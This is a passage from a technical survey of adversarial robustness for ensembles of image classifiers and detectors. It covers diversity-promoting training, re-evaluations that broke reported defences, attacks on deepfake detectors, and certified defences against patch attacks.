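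Xu and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They repeated the attack on their own MNIST network with a much stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack succeeded 68 percent of the time when any wrong digit would do, compared with 100 percent in the original experiment, and 24 percent of the time when the target was the least likely digit. They also objected that the attack had no limit on how much it could change a pixel, which often produced suspicious-looking digits. When they capped the change to any one pixel at 0.3, the success rate was at most 1 percent.

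The objection about visible changes is fair. A distortion of 4.76 is equivalent to switching about 23 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels from black to white. He and colleagues call this "very small", but Carlini and Wagner, writing about another defence, said that people begin to notice the tampering at 3.81. The cap on how much any single pixel can change is a less convincing test, because an attack that minimises L2 distance isn't the best one to use under that cap. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks get past the joint detector with minimal visible distortion.

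*Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble of Specialized Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that white-box attacks succeed considerably less often against a specialist ensemble with a simple voting rule than against one network or a plain ensemble. In the 2017 experiment by He and colleagues, however, the specialists did worst against the attacks they should have handled best, those aimed at a digit that adversarial examples commonly produce from the original. The average distortion in those attacks was only 1.86.

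### How far the 2017 result reaches

He and colleagues sampled 100 test images from each collection and left out those the classifier already got wrong. With so few images, the true success rate could be a few percentage points below a perfect score. The images were also tiny and the networks small by later standards. That doesn't necessarily favour the defender, since Carlini and Wagner note that classifiers for the larger photographs in ImageNet are even easier to attack.

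All of these were white-box attacks. Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker can fool a single detector with less knowledge. They gave the attacker one half of the MNIST training images and the defender the other half. The attacker trained a copy of a defence closely related to Gong's and built adversarial examples against that copy. Of these examples, 98 percent fooled the defender's version. Carlini and Wagner report identical results for Gong's own detector. Warren He and colleagues did not repeat this test for the three detectors together.

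### Seventy-two weak defences

In *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong* (2020), Meng, Su and colleagues argued that the combinations of 2017 had failed because they were too small, each using fewer than three weak defences. That seems inconsistent with the three detectors and 21 digit classifiers used in 2017. But they did test a much larger ensemble of 72 networks, each trained on MNIST images that had gone through a different transformation, such as rotation, shifting, compression or added noise. A new image goes through all 72 transformations, and the networks vote.

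The ensemble worked very well against attackers who didn't know about the defence. In one case it classified 98.56 percent of the altered digits correctly, compared with 3.43 percent for an undefended network. For the white-box test, Meng and colleagues chose one network at random, altered the image to fool it, and counted how many of the others now failed. They repeated this until 65 of the 72 networks failed or the total change reached a limit. The majority vote stayed above 90 percent accuracy under tight limits but fell to 6 percent under the loosest, which allowed an L2 change as large as the picture itself. Each such image took about ten minutes to make, and a separate detector caught 89.8 percent of them.

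These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. Meng et al. computed each change with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and does not minimise the change. He et al. had warned that this method can fail where a longer search succeeds. The separate detector was adapted from Feinman's published code, and the attack was not designed to evade it, although Carlini and Wagner had already shown how to do so on MNIST.

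The revised paper, *ATHENA* (2020), moved to CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and used 22 transformations. The same kind of attack fooled the vote in 7.4 percent of cases under the tightest limit and 71.8 percent under the loosest, where each image took 34 seconds to make. Meng and colleagues also tried an attack closer to the 2017 method, which optimises one image against the average score of all the networks the attacker knows. It succeeded more often as the attacker knew more networks, even though the changes to the image got no larger.

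Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) then asked in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* whether the protection came from the voting or from the transformations. They separated reversible transformations, such as shifts, flips and quarter turns, from those that destroy information, such as compression and blurring. If a network sees only rotated images, an attacker can rotate the image, alter it to fool that network, and rotate it back.

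Adversarial examples built in this way against one network fooled other networks that used reversible transformations 59.71 percent of the time on average, even though each network had trained on differently transformed images. Attacking a single network cut the accuracy of the whole reversible ensemble to 32.64 percent on average. Some attacks that did little harm when aimed at one network did much more when Liao and colleagues computed a change for every network and merged the changes into one. The merged version of DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, left the ensemble about 20 percent accurate.

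Ensembles with irreversible transformations were more robust, with around 50 percent accuracy against a many-step attack, but adding more networks made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that the limited protection comes mainly from the loss of information and hardly at all from the number of votes. The 50 percent figure may overstate the protection, because they tested these ensembles only with attacks that transfer. They could not use the merged attack, which has to carry each change back through the transformation, because that is impossible when the transformation is irreversible. Colour reduction had obstructed the optimiser in a similar way in 2017, but He and colleagues still found a successful adversarial image for every original.

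## Ensembles trained to disagree

The detectors that He and colleagues combined in 2017 came from three separate projects, and nobody had trained them to fail on different images. Later researchers tried to fix this by training all the members together and penalising them for being too alike, hoping that an image change that fools one member won't fool the others. The linear model gives some reason to expect this to help, because a lower ρ forced the attacker to make a larger change.

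### Disagreement about the wrong answers

The simplest way to train an ensemble is to minimise the sum of its members' losses. Each member then learns what it would have learned alone, and members that learn from the same photographs tend to develop similar weaknesses. To make the members differ, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, promoted disagreement about the wrong answers, since disagreement about the right one would reduce accuracy.

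Suppose several networks classify a photograph of a cat, and each gives "cat" a probability of 90 percent. The other 10 percent goes to the nine remaining classes of CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues take each network's list of wrong-class probabilities, scale it to length 1, and compute

D = det(UᵀU),

where the columns of U are the scaled lists. D is the squared volume of the box that these lists span as vectors. It is 0 if two networks give the same list and 1 if all the lists are perpendicular. For two networks it equals 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their lists. If one network divides its 10 percent between "dog" and "deer" in the ratio 3 to 4 and another in the ratio 4 to 3, the cosine is 0.96 and D is only 0.08. If the second network gives its whole 10 percent to "truck", D is 1. Probabilities can't be negative, so two lists are perpendicular only when they have no wrong class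 in common.

Training then minimises

Σₖ Lₖ − α·H(F) − β·log D,

where Lₖ is the loss of member k and F is the averaged prediction. H is the entropy, which grows as the prediction spreads over more classes, and α and β are weights. The last two terms make up the *adaptive diversity promoting* regulariser, or ADP. Pang and colleagues prove that log D achieves nothing without the entropy term. With α = 0, the best solution is for every member to give the right class 100 percent, just as in ordinary training. D depends only on the proportions within the leftover probability, not on its size, so a leftover close to zero is enough. The entropy term keeps the leftover from vanishing.

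ADP controls what the members predict for the training photographs, but not how those predictions change when someone alters the pixels. Two networks may have different second choices for the cat and still lose confidence in "cat" under the same small change. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that between 60 and 70 percent of the attacks on one member of a three-network ensemble trained with ADP also fooled another.

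### Penalties on gradients and hidden features

Kariyappa and Qureshi's GAL, also from 2019, works on the gradients instead. Its penalty increases the angle between the members' loss gradients, which for linear detectors would lower ρ directly. *TRS* criticizes this objective because two models reach its minimum when the cosine between their gradients is −1, where any change that makes one model more certain makes the other less certain. Such models contradict each other, which is not the kind of diversity an ensemble needs. GAL also failed to separate all its members in practice. When Yang and colleagues tested three of them, more than 80 percent of the adversarial examples transferred between the first and the second.

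DVERGE, the method that Yang and colleagues proposed, trains each network on the weaknesses of the others. Take a photograph of a ship, xₛ, with the label yₛ, and a photograph of a cat, x. For network j, the method searches for a slightly altered ship picture that produces almost the same output in one hidden layer as the cat does:

zⱼ = the z that minimises ‖hⱼ(z) − hⱼ(x)‖², subject to ‖z − xₛ‖ ≤ ε,

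where hⱼ is the output of that layer. A person still sees a ship, but network j will usually report a cat. The altered picture therefore contains the faint patterns that network j associates with cats and that people don't notice. Every other network i then learns to classify the picture as a ship, by minimising

Σ_{j≠i} Lᵢ(zⱼ, yₛ).

Training alternates between the networks, so each keeps adjusting to the current weaknesses of the others. With this training, only 3 to 6 percent of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another.

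That is a large improvement on 60 to 70 percent, but Yang and colleagues describe the ensemble's robustness against white-box attacks as "still quite low". They expected this, because DVERGE spreads the weaknesses across its members without removing them. An attacker who knows every member does not need an attack on one to transfer to the others, and can search for a single change that exploits several weaknesses at once.

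### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

A real network's gradient, unlike a linear detector's, can turn sharply a short distance from the original picture. Two networks with perpendicular gradients at the original picture can then have parallel ones at the altered picture. *TRS* makes this precise with an upper bound on transfer, to go with the lower bound in the earlier calculation. For a targeted attack that never fails on the first model, the probability that it works on both is at most

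(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on ordinary data, and ℓ is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's wrong answer on an unaltered picture. B is the largest size of any gradient, S is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs, and ε is the budget. β is the fastest rate at which a gradient can change, which is small for a smooth model. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

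An example with invented numbers shows how S and β affect the bound. Let ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.1, ℓ = 3, ε = 0.5 and B = 2. With linear models (β = 0) and parallel gradients (S = 1), the bound is 10 percent. Making the gradients perpendicular lowers it to 7.7 percent. With the gradients still perpendicular, raising β to 4 increases the bound to 34 percent. At β = 6 the denominator is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

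The TRS training method therefore adds two penalties for every pair of members:

a·|cos(g₁, g₂)| + b·max(‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖),

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients and a and b are weights. Because of the absolute value, the first penalty is smallest at 90 degrees and not at 180. The second stands in for smoothness, which is hard to compute directly. The method searches a small neighbourhood of each photograph for the place where the gradients are largest, and then trains the networks to make them smaller there.

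*TRS* compares these methods on CIFAR-10. The figures below are *robust accuracy*, the share of test photographs that an ensemble still classifies correctly under attack. Each budget is the most an attack can change any pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Training method | One-step attack, 0.02 | 50-step attack, 0.01 | 50-step attack, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
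| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Gradient angle only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Angle, plus gradient size at the photograph itself | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The fourth row is the clearest evidence for the theory. An ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients kept 56.1 percent accuracy against an attack that computes the gradient once. Its accuracy fell to zero against an attack that had half the budget but recomputed the gradient at every step. Penalising the size of the gradients at the photographs helped a little, and extending the penalty to their neighbourhoods helped much more.

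The smoothness penalty also contributed slightly more than the angle penalty when each was tested separately. A network with small gradients everywhere near an image is harder to fool even by itself, so part of the gain probably comes from stronger members rather than from disagreement.

### Longer attacks on diverse ensembles

The figures for TRS and DVERGE come from attacks that the TRS researchers ran themselves, and the history of ADP is a reason to treat those figures as upper limits. Pang and colleagues had reported 48.4 percent accuracy under attack for their strongest CIFAR-10 ensemble at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues used the published code and models and found that the original attacks had stopped too early. Those attacks started from the original photograph and took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel could reach its limit only if every step pushed it in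 the same direction.

Making the attack's steps three times as large cut the accuracy to 26 percent. Using 250 steps lowered it to 10 percent, and making three attempts on each photograph lowered it to 7 percent. Tramèr and colleagues then added a different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily distorted picture that the ensemble already gets wrong and works back towards the original. This reduced the accuracy to 5 percent, and repeating it a few times reduced the accuracy to zero.

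Tramèr and colleagues also examined an ensemble by Verma and Swami (2019) that borrows from error-correcting codes. Each network sorts the picture into one of two groups of classes, with the classes grouped differently for each network, and the combined results identify the class. There are more networks than needed to tell the classes apart, so a few errors should not change the result. However, the code tolerates only a limited number of errors, and nothing limits how many networks one altered picture can fool. Verma and Swami reported 57 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to under 5 percent.

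In the original results, the ensemble seemed to keep nearly 40 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.5, but that budget is large enough to turn every photograph into the same flat grey. No classifier could be right 40 percent of the time on identical grey squares from ten classes, so the attack must have been failing for numerical reasons.

A third ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote of three networks that store numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran an ordinary 100-step attack on the average. They had expected to need a more refined attack, because a majority vote is not an average, but this one reduced accuracy to 1.5 percent at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

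### One network, many resolutions and layers

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) builds an ensemble inside a single network. The network processes several copies of a picture at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, each with random noise, small shifts and colour changes. It also makes a separate prediction from each of several layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that an attack that changes the final answer from "dog" to "car" leaves the features in the intermediate layers mostly dog-like.

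A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores, so that no predictor can dominate just because its scores are large. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the predictors, and takes the median or the k-th highest remaining score for each class. This is meant to stop an attacker from making one predictor so confident that it dominates the average. But as with the median of three image models, one altered picture can change all the scores together.

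Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100 without training on adversarial examples. They used attacks from AutoAttack, a standard suite, with the usual perturbation budget for these datasets, 8/255 (about 0.031).

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the published code and measured accuracies of 61.8 and 47.9 percent under AutoAttack. They then plotted the loss around a photograph and found many spikes, which make the gradient nearly useless for guiding an attack. This problem is called *gradient masking*. The random changes to the input caused much of it, and CrossMax caused more.

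Zhang and colleagues attacked the defence through an easier version of the same network. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, altered pictures to fool that version, and then tested those pictures on the full defence. On CIFAR-10, a direct 500-step attack on the full defence had left 54.0 percent of pictures correctly classified. Using the plain average lowered this to 32.6 percent, and averaging the gradient over many random draws lowered it to 27.5 percent. More steps, more draws and a different loss function lowered it to 11.3 percent. When a picture counted as safe only if it survived both this attack and a second, similar one, 10.9 percent were safe on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 percent on CIFAR-100.

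| Defence | Images | Budget | Reported | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting code | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 72% (62% with the published code) | 11% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-100 | 0.031 | 48% | 14% |

The last two results rest on 100 test images each, so they could be off by several percentage points. Fort found a bug in an earlier version of the evaluation that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also reported 78 and 51 percent for a version with some adversarial training, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it because neither the models nor their training code was public.

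### Comparison with adversarially trained models

*Adversarial training*, which needs no ensemble, creates adversarial examples against a model as it learns and trains the model to classify them correctly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan say their 78 percent on CIFAR-10 and 51 percent on CIFAR-100 beat the best existing results by 5 and 9 points, which puts the leading adversarially trained models of August 2024 at about 73 and 42 percent.

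Those figures also come from AutoAttack, which badly overestimated the CrossMax network's robustness. They still deserve more trust, because Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers eventually broke every empirical defence of this kind except adversarial training. The comparison with the diverse ensembles is unequal, since ADP and DVERGE used small 20-layer networks and the leading adversarially trained models are much larger. But the gap is wide, with the TRS ensemble down to 15.1 percent at two-thirds of the budget.

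Adversarial training also improves ensembles, including the pair of networks that Grefenstette and colleagues trained jointly. Adding diversity to adversarial training has mixed effects. Yang and colleagues found that combining DVERGE with adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary photographs and resistance to transferred attacks, compared with adversarial training alone. The combination did worse against large white-box changes. They attribute this to limited capacity, since a network that learns more of the faint patterns has less capacity for the robust ones.

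More recent work has not changed this order. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) still calls adversarial training the de facto standard. *Learning from Peers* (2025) starts from adversarial training of the whole ensemble. It argues that ADP, GAL and TRS use one shared optimiser, so an adjustment that helps one member can harm another, and that DVERGE gives each member its own optimiser but ignores attacks on the ensemble as a whole. The paper's own method uses separate optimisers and a joint objective, and it had the lowest attack success rates in the paper's tests, both within and between members.

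*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) trains each classifier on a different subset of the input features and picks some of them at random for every prediction. A convincing test would need an attack that averages over many random selections, as Zhang and colleagues did with random noise.

### Attackers without access to the models

Diversity helps most against an attacker who can't inspect the ensemble and has to build adversarial examples on substitute models. *TRS* used three substitute ensembles with ordinary training and counted a photograph as lost if any of 18 attempts succeeded. At a perturbation budget of 0.06 on CIFAR-10, almost twice the usual one, the TRS ensemble kept over 25 percent accuracy, while all the others kept less than 6 percent. DVERGE ensembles also became more robust as Yang and colleagues added members, a trend that was less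 clear for the other methods they compared.

These attackers did not know what kind of defence they faced. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that the gradients of robustly trained models resemble each other more than they resemble those of ordinary models, even when the architectures differ greatly. An attacker who guesses the type of defence can therefore choose a better substitute. This helped only modestly in the paper's ImageNet experiments, where the best such attack succeeded 12.5 percent of the time against the strongest target, a single adversarially trained network. Here too, a designer worried mainly about transferred attacks could use such a network instead of an ensemble.

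Even without an attacker, averaging several networks generally improves accuracy and gives better estimates of how uncertain a prediction is. *CARE* (2024) finds that earlier security studies conflict and concludes that it remains unclear whether ensembles make a system more robust to attacks.

### Different object detectors on the same picture

Another way to get diversity is to combine models with different designs. Wu, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness*, did this with three object detectors, SSD, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Each one draws boxes around the objects it finds. The ensemble groups boxes that have the same label if the area two boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. It accepts a group if at least half of the detectors contributed to it, which here means two of the three. It then merges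 the boxes in the group, giving more weight to the confident ones.

The paper derives a formula for how much a small change to the picture can raise the ensemble's loss. With N detectors whose gradients all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the formula reduces to

σ · √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N),

where σ measures the typical size of one detector's gradient. Apart from σ, this is exactly the length of the averaged weight vector in the linear model, so the same limit on the benefit of extra detectors applies. The derivation also assumes that the change is vanishingly small, which leaves out the curvature that matters in the TRS bound. And it assumes that the gradients average zero because the models have finished training. Training brings the gradient with respect to a model's weights close to zero, but an attacker uses the gradient with respect to the pixels.

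Different designs can fail together even without an attack, as one of Wu and colleagues' examples shows. In a street scene, SSD and YOLOv3 both missed a bus, so the ensemble missed it too. Faster R-CNN falsely detected a person beside the bus. Adding a fourth network, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, let the ensemble detect the bus with a confidence of 0.573.

### Deepfake detectors

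Deepfake detection is a practical test of these ideas, because the forger controls the whole image. In *Adversarially robust deepfake media detection using fused convolutional neural network predictions*, Khan, Artusi and Dai (2021) combined the predictions of three networks, VGG16, InceptionV3 and XceptionNet. All three networks examine the same video frames, so the system is a model ensemble, although they call it fusion. It classified 96.5 percent of 400 test videos correctly. They also claim that if an attack compromises one model, "the prediction fusion does not let it affect the overall classification".

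That can be true when an attack fools one network and the other two are still clearly right. But a forger has no reason to target only one network, and recent attacks target several from the start.

*MS-GAGA* (Ho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack on the images of the AADD-2025 challenge, a competition in attacking deepfake detectors. The set contains 693 high-quality and 710 low-quality fake portraits, the latter resized and compressed to resemble pictures from social media. The attack searches for one change that works against several substitute detectors, with extra weight on those hardest to fool. The two targets were ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, both of which classified every unaltered fake as fake.

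| Attack | Fools ResNet-50 | Fools DenseNet-121 | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 56.3% | 56.6% | 73.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 73.7% | 71.0% | 91.3 |
| MS-GAGA | 99.6% | 98.8% | 69.0 |

The success rates came with more visible changes to the images, and MS-GAGA scored lowest on a similarity scale where 100 means an identical image. The attack also relied partly on the target detectors, using their answers to help choose between two altered versions of each set of images. Ho and colleagues report the success rate for each detector separately, so their results don't show how often a single altered image would fool a majority of three detectors.

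Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, removed the first of these advantages by not letting the attack query the targets. They also made the targets less like the substitutes. The three substitutes were convolutional networks, as in the 2021 ensemble, while the two targets were transformers, which had been harder to fool with earlier transfer attacks. A language model chose and mixed five kinds of alteration using feedback from the substitutes alone. On both the high-quality and the low-quality AADD-2025 images, Korgialas and colleagues report a substantially higher success rate against the unseen transformers than earlier attacks achieved.

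Adding a transformer to three convolutional networks gives less protection than the difference in design suggests, because all four receive the same altered image. D4, another deepfake detector, instead gives each model a different part of the image's frequency spectrum.

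## Dividing the input so that an attack reaches few votes

In the deepfake ensembles described so far, every model receives the whole image. *D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each of its four networks a different quarter of the image's frequency components, with the rest set to zero. These components come from the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies.

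This works only if a small part of the spectrum is enough to recognise a fake. Hooda and colleagues trained a simple classifier on random subsets of the frequency components, and it still detected deepfakes well when it used only about 6 percent of the components. Random subsets of pixels did not work nearly as well, because image generators leave traces that are spread more evenly across the frequencies than across the pixels.

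### Four networks with no frequency in common

Attackers can exploit some frequencies more easily than others, and a network that held most of the exploitable ones would be an easy target. Hooda and colleagues therefore give every component a saliency score:

sᵢ = the average of gᵢ · δᵢ over many deepfakes,

where δᵢ is the change that a 1,000-step attack makes to component i, and gᵢ is the detector's gradient for that component at the altered image. A component scores high if the attack changes it a lot and the output reacts strongly. The researchers then rank the components and deal them out like cards, one to each network in turn.

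Their theoretical argument counts the directions in which an attack can succeed. Suppose a change of size ε fools a network if it raises the loss by γ, and the loss rises steadily along its gradient g. The number of mutually perpendicular changes that all fool the network is then at most

k = ε²‖g‖² / γ².

Now take n similar networks with no frequency in common, and let the detector report a fake if any one of them does. The attacker has to raise all n losses by γ, or nγ in total. The n gradients are perpendicular because they have no component in common, so their sum has a squared length of n‖g‖². Putting both into the formula gives

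k = ε² · n‖g‖² / (nγ)² = ε²‖g‖² / (nγ²).

With four networks, the attacker has a quarter as many directions of attack as against one of them alone. Under a majority vote, using n networks reduces the number of directions by a factor of only about n/2, since fooling half the networks is enough.

An attacker who can only submit images and observe the answers has to find one of these directions by trial and error, which takes longer when there are fewer of them, but one who knows the networks can compute a direction from the gradients and needs only one. In the formula, k reaches 1 when ε is √n · γ/‖g‖. For four networks that is twice the change needed for one, the same factor of √n as for perpendicular detectors in the linear model. The attacker can also change every network's share of the spectrum at once. Each wave pattern covers the whole picture, so altering a single pixel changes nearly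 all the components and affects all four networks.

Hooda and colleagues leave defence against white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the detector, to future work. They argue that commercial deepfake detectors usually hide their models behind a web service. They tested six black-box attacks on 100 deepfakes, with up to 50,000 queries per attack, which would cost roughly 50 to 75 dollars on a commercial service. The table gives the success rates of three of the attacks. Average precision measures how well a detector separates fakes from real images, and 100 percent is perfect.

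| Detector | Average precision, no attack | SurFree | QEBA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three network designs, whole image (Khan and colleagues' ensemble) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Three other designs, adversarially trained | 100% | 91% | 97% | 19% |
| One network, whole spectrum, adversarially trained | 98% | 93% | 53% | 6% |
| D4, four networks, adversarially trained | 93% | 28% | 2% | 8% |

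Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of dividing the spectrum. Dividing it made no useful difference against the Boundary attack, but it cut SurFree's success rate from 93 to 28 percent, which matters more because an attacker would pick the method that works best. All six attacks failed on every fake from another image generator, though an attack that uses gradients could still find adversarial examples that these searches missed.

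Mixing network designs removed the protection. Attacks succeeded 33 percent of the time against three networks of the same design, but 99 percent against three networks of different designs. Hooda and colleagues had computed the saliency scores on only one of these designs, so the other two networks probably did not get equally robust shares of the input.

### Strips of an image and a patch of known size

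A sticker on a road sign changes only one part of the picture. Researchers model such an attack as a *patch*, a square of m × m pixels that the attacker can place anywhere and fill with any colours. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the patch's limited size to provide *certificates* for some decisions, which are proofs that no attack within a stated limit can change a given decision.

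The classifier is a single network that votes many times on one image. For each vote, it gets only a vertical strip s pixels wide, and all pixels outside the strip are replaced with a special "no data" value. One strip starts at every pixel column, and strips that run past the right edge continue at the left, so an image 32 pixels wide gives 32 strips. The network may abstain on a strip that contains nothing useful. The class with the most votes wins.

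If a patch starts at column i, it covers columns i to i + m − 1. A strip overlaps it if the strip starts anywhere from column i − s + 1 to column i + m − 1, which makes m + s − 1 possible starting columns. The patch can't affect any other vote. In the worst case, each affected strip takes one vote from the leading class and gives one to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The decision is therefore safe if

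lead > 2(m + s − 1).

With strips 4 pixels wide and a patch 5 pixels wide, the patch touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 strips, so any lead above 16 gives a certificate. Suppose 25 strips vote "cat", 5 vote "dog" and 2 abstain. The lead is 20, and the worst patch still leaves "cat" ahead by 17 votes to 13. If the vote is 22 to 8, the lead is only 14, and a patch could change the result to 14 to 16. A lead of exactly 16 can end in a tie, which the classifier resolves by class order.

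If all n votes agree, the lead is n and the condition becomes n > 2q, where q is the number of votes the attacker can reach. This is the 2q + 1 rule for false sensors, applied to parts of one picture. In practice, the certificate needs more than 17 strips because many unaltered strips contain too little of the object and produce wrong votes.

The choice of strip width involves a trade-off, as Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 with a 5 × 5 patch show:

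| Strip width | Strips touched, of 32 | Lead must exceed | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the system both classifies correctly and certifies. Wider strips show the network more of the object, so its votes are more accurate, but the patch touches more strips. On separate test images, the 4-pixel strips reached 57.6 percent certified accuracy, compared with 30.3 percent for the best earlier method.

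Square blocks work almost as well as strips. The best block size for CIFAR-10 was 12 × 12. With blocks of that size, a 5 × 5 patch touches 256 of the 1,024 possible blocks, or a quarter of the votes, the same share as with 4-pixel strips. Scattered pixels do much worse. If each vote uses 50 randomly chosen pixels, the patch touches about 72 percent of the votes, and Levine and Feizi could certify no images.

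A certificate also holds against attacks not yet invented. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) finds that adaptive attacks can largely bypass existing patch defences, while certified defences rule them out within their stated limits. But those limits are strict. A horizontal line one pixel high across the whole image touches every strip, although it has only 32 pixels, compared with 25 in the patch. Two 5 × 5 patches far apart touch 16 strips, so they would require a lead above 32, which is impossible. A sticker also looks larger as a car approaches. If it grows from 5 to 10 pixels wide, it touches 13 strips and the required lead rises from above 16 to above 26.

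The method gives no guarantee against an attack that makes small changes to every pixel, which reaches all the votes. Levine and Feizi tested such an attack and found that their classifier did somewhat worse against it than an undefended network.

### Hiding the patch with masks

PatchCleanser, another certified defence, covers parts of the image and classifies what remains. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to road signs, using 36 square masks arranged so that any patch of the assumed size falls entirely under at least one of them.

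The network classifies the image once under each mask. If all 36 answers agree, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, for each mask whose answer differs from the majority, the system keeps that mask on the image and adds each of the other masks in turn. If the differing answer stays the same under every second mask, the system returns it. If no differing answer passes this test, the system returns the majority answer.

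An image gets a certificate if the network classifies the clean version correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two masks. This is enough because one of the masks hides the patch. Under that mask, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the network gives the right answer and keeps giving it under any second mask. A wrong answer can't stay the same under every second mask, because one of them hides the patch and restores the right answer.

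With an ordinary ResNet-50 network, this masking defence certified only 4.8 percent of the test images. The mask that hides a patch can also hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, making 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on images covered by pairs of the same masks, especially masks near the centre, and certified accuracy rose to 60.0 percent. They tested on 2,000 images, used only digital patches, and trained each network once.

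### Sampling from several sources

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applies the counting argument to systems with several sources. Each source i has nᵢ elements, such as pixels or video frames. The system independently picks kᵢ elements at random from each source i and runs an ordinary fusion model on the elements it picked. It repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. The attacker knows the model and may change up to rᵢ elements in each source to any values, in all sources at once.

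A sample is unaffected if it contains no changed element. The probability of this is

π = Πᵢ C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ) / C(nᵢ, kᵢ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements out of n, and Πᵢ means that the fractions for all the sources are multiplied together. Let p_A be the probability that a sample gives the leading answer and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. Apart from small rounding terms, the theorem guarantees the decision if

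p_A − p_B > 2(1 − π).

As with the strips, the lead must be more than twice the share of samples that the attack can affect. There are far too many possible samples to try them all, so Wang, Fu and colleagues drew 100 and used cautious estimates of p_A and p_B, which leaves a 0.1 percent chance of a mistaken certificate.

The first test of the method used RAVDESS, a collection of clips in which actors speak with one of seven emotions. Each clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio elements, and the system keeps 5 of the frames and 1,000 of the audio elements. An attacker who changes 8 frames and 8 audio elements leaves π at about 0.61, so the lead must exceed 0.78. The system certified correct answers for more than 40 percent of the clips, while a baseline that samples from both sources as one pool certified none.

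The sample size alone explains why certified accuracy fell to zero when the attacker could change 10 of each. The required lead is then about 0.93, but the cautious estimate of p_A is only about 0.92 even if all 100 samples give the same answer. By a similar calculation, the baseline could not have certified any clip at 8 changes with so few samples. More samples would help both methods but require more computation.

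The certificate is also limited because 8 audio elements amount to less than half a millisecond of sound in a 3.6-second clip. An attacker who plays a noise in the room changes far more than that.

The second task was to mark the road in KITTI images, using a colour image and a depth image of 465,750 pixels each. *MMCert* beat the baseline at every budget tested, on all three measures of accuracy. The system kept 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels per sample. With those settings, π falls below one half once the attacker changes 36 colour pixels, and no lead is then large enough for a certificate. This rules out certifying against a 6 × 6 sticker, even though it covers less than 0.01% of the image. The theorem must hold for 36 changed pixels scattered anywhere, while the strip method gains from assuming that they lie together.

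Wang, Fu and colleagues recommend sampling fewer elements from the source that an attacker can change more, as long as ordinary accuracy doesn't suffer. This doesn't help if the attacker controls a whole source. Every sample then contains changed elements, so π is zero and the required lead is above 2. The lead can't be that large because it is a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

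### One camera against two sensors

By the 2q + 1 rule, if one of two sensors with one vote each is false, the other can't outvote it. A camera image divided into 32 strips, with one vote per strip, can produce a lead of up to 32 votes, and a lead of 17 is enough to withstand a 5-pixel patch. One camera can therefore have a guarantee against a small sticker that a camera and a LiDAR with one vote each do not have.

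If the attacker can alter the whole camera image, the strips offer no guarantee, and neither does the pair of sensors without a third to break the tie.

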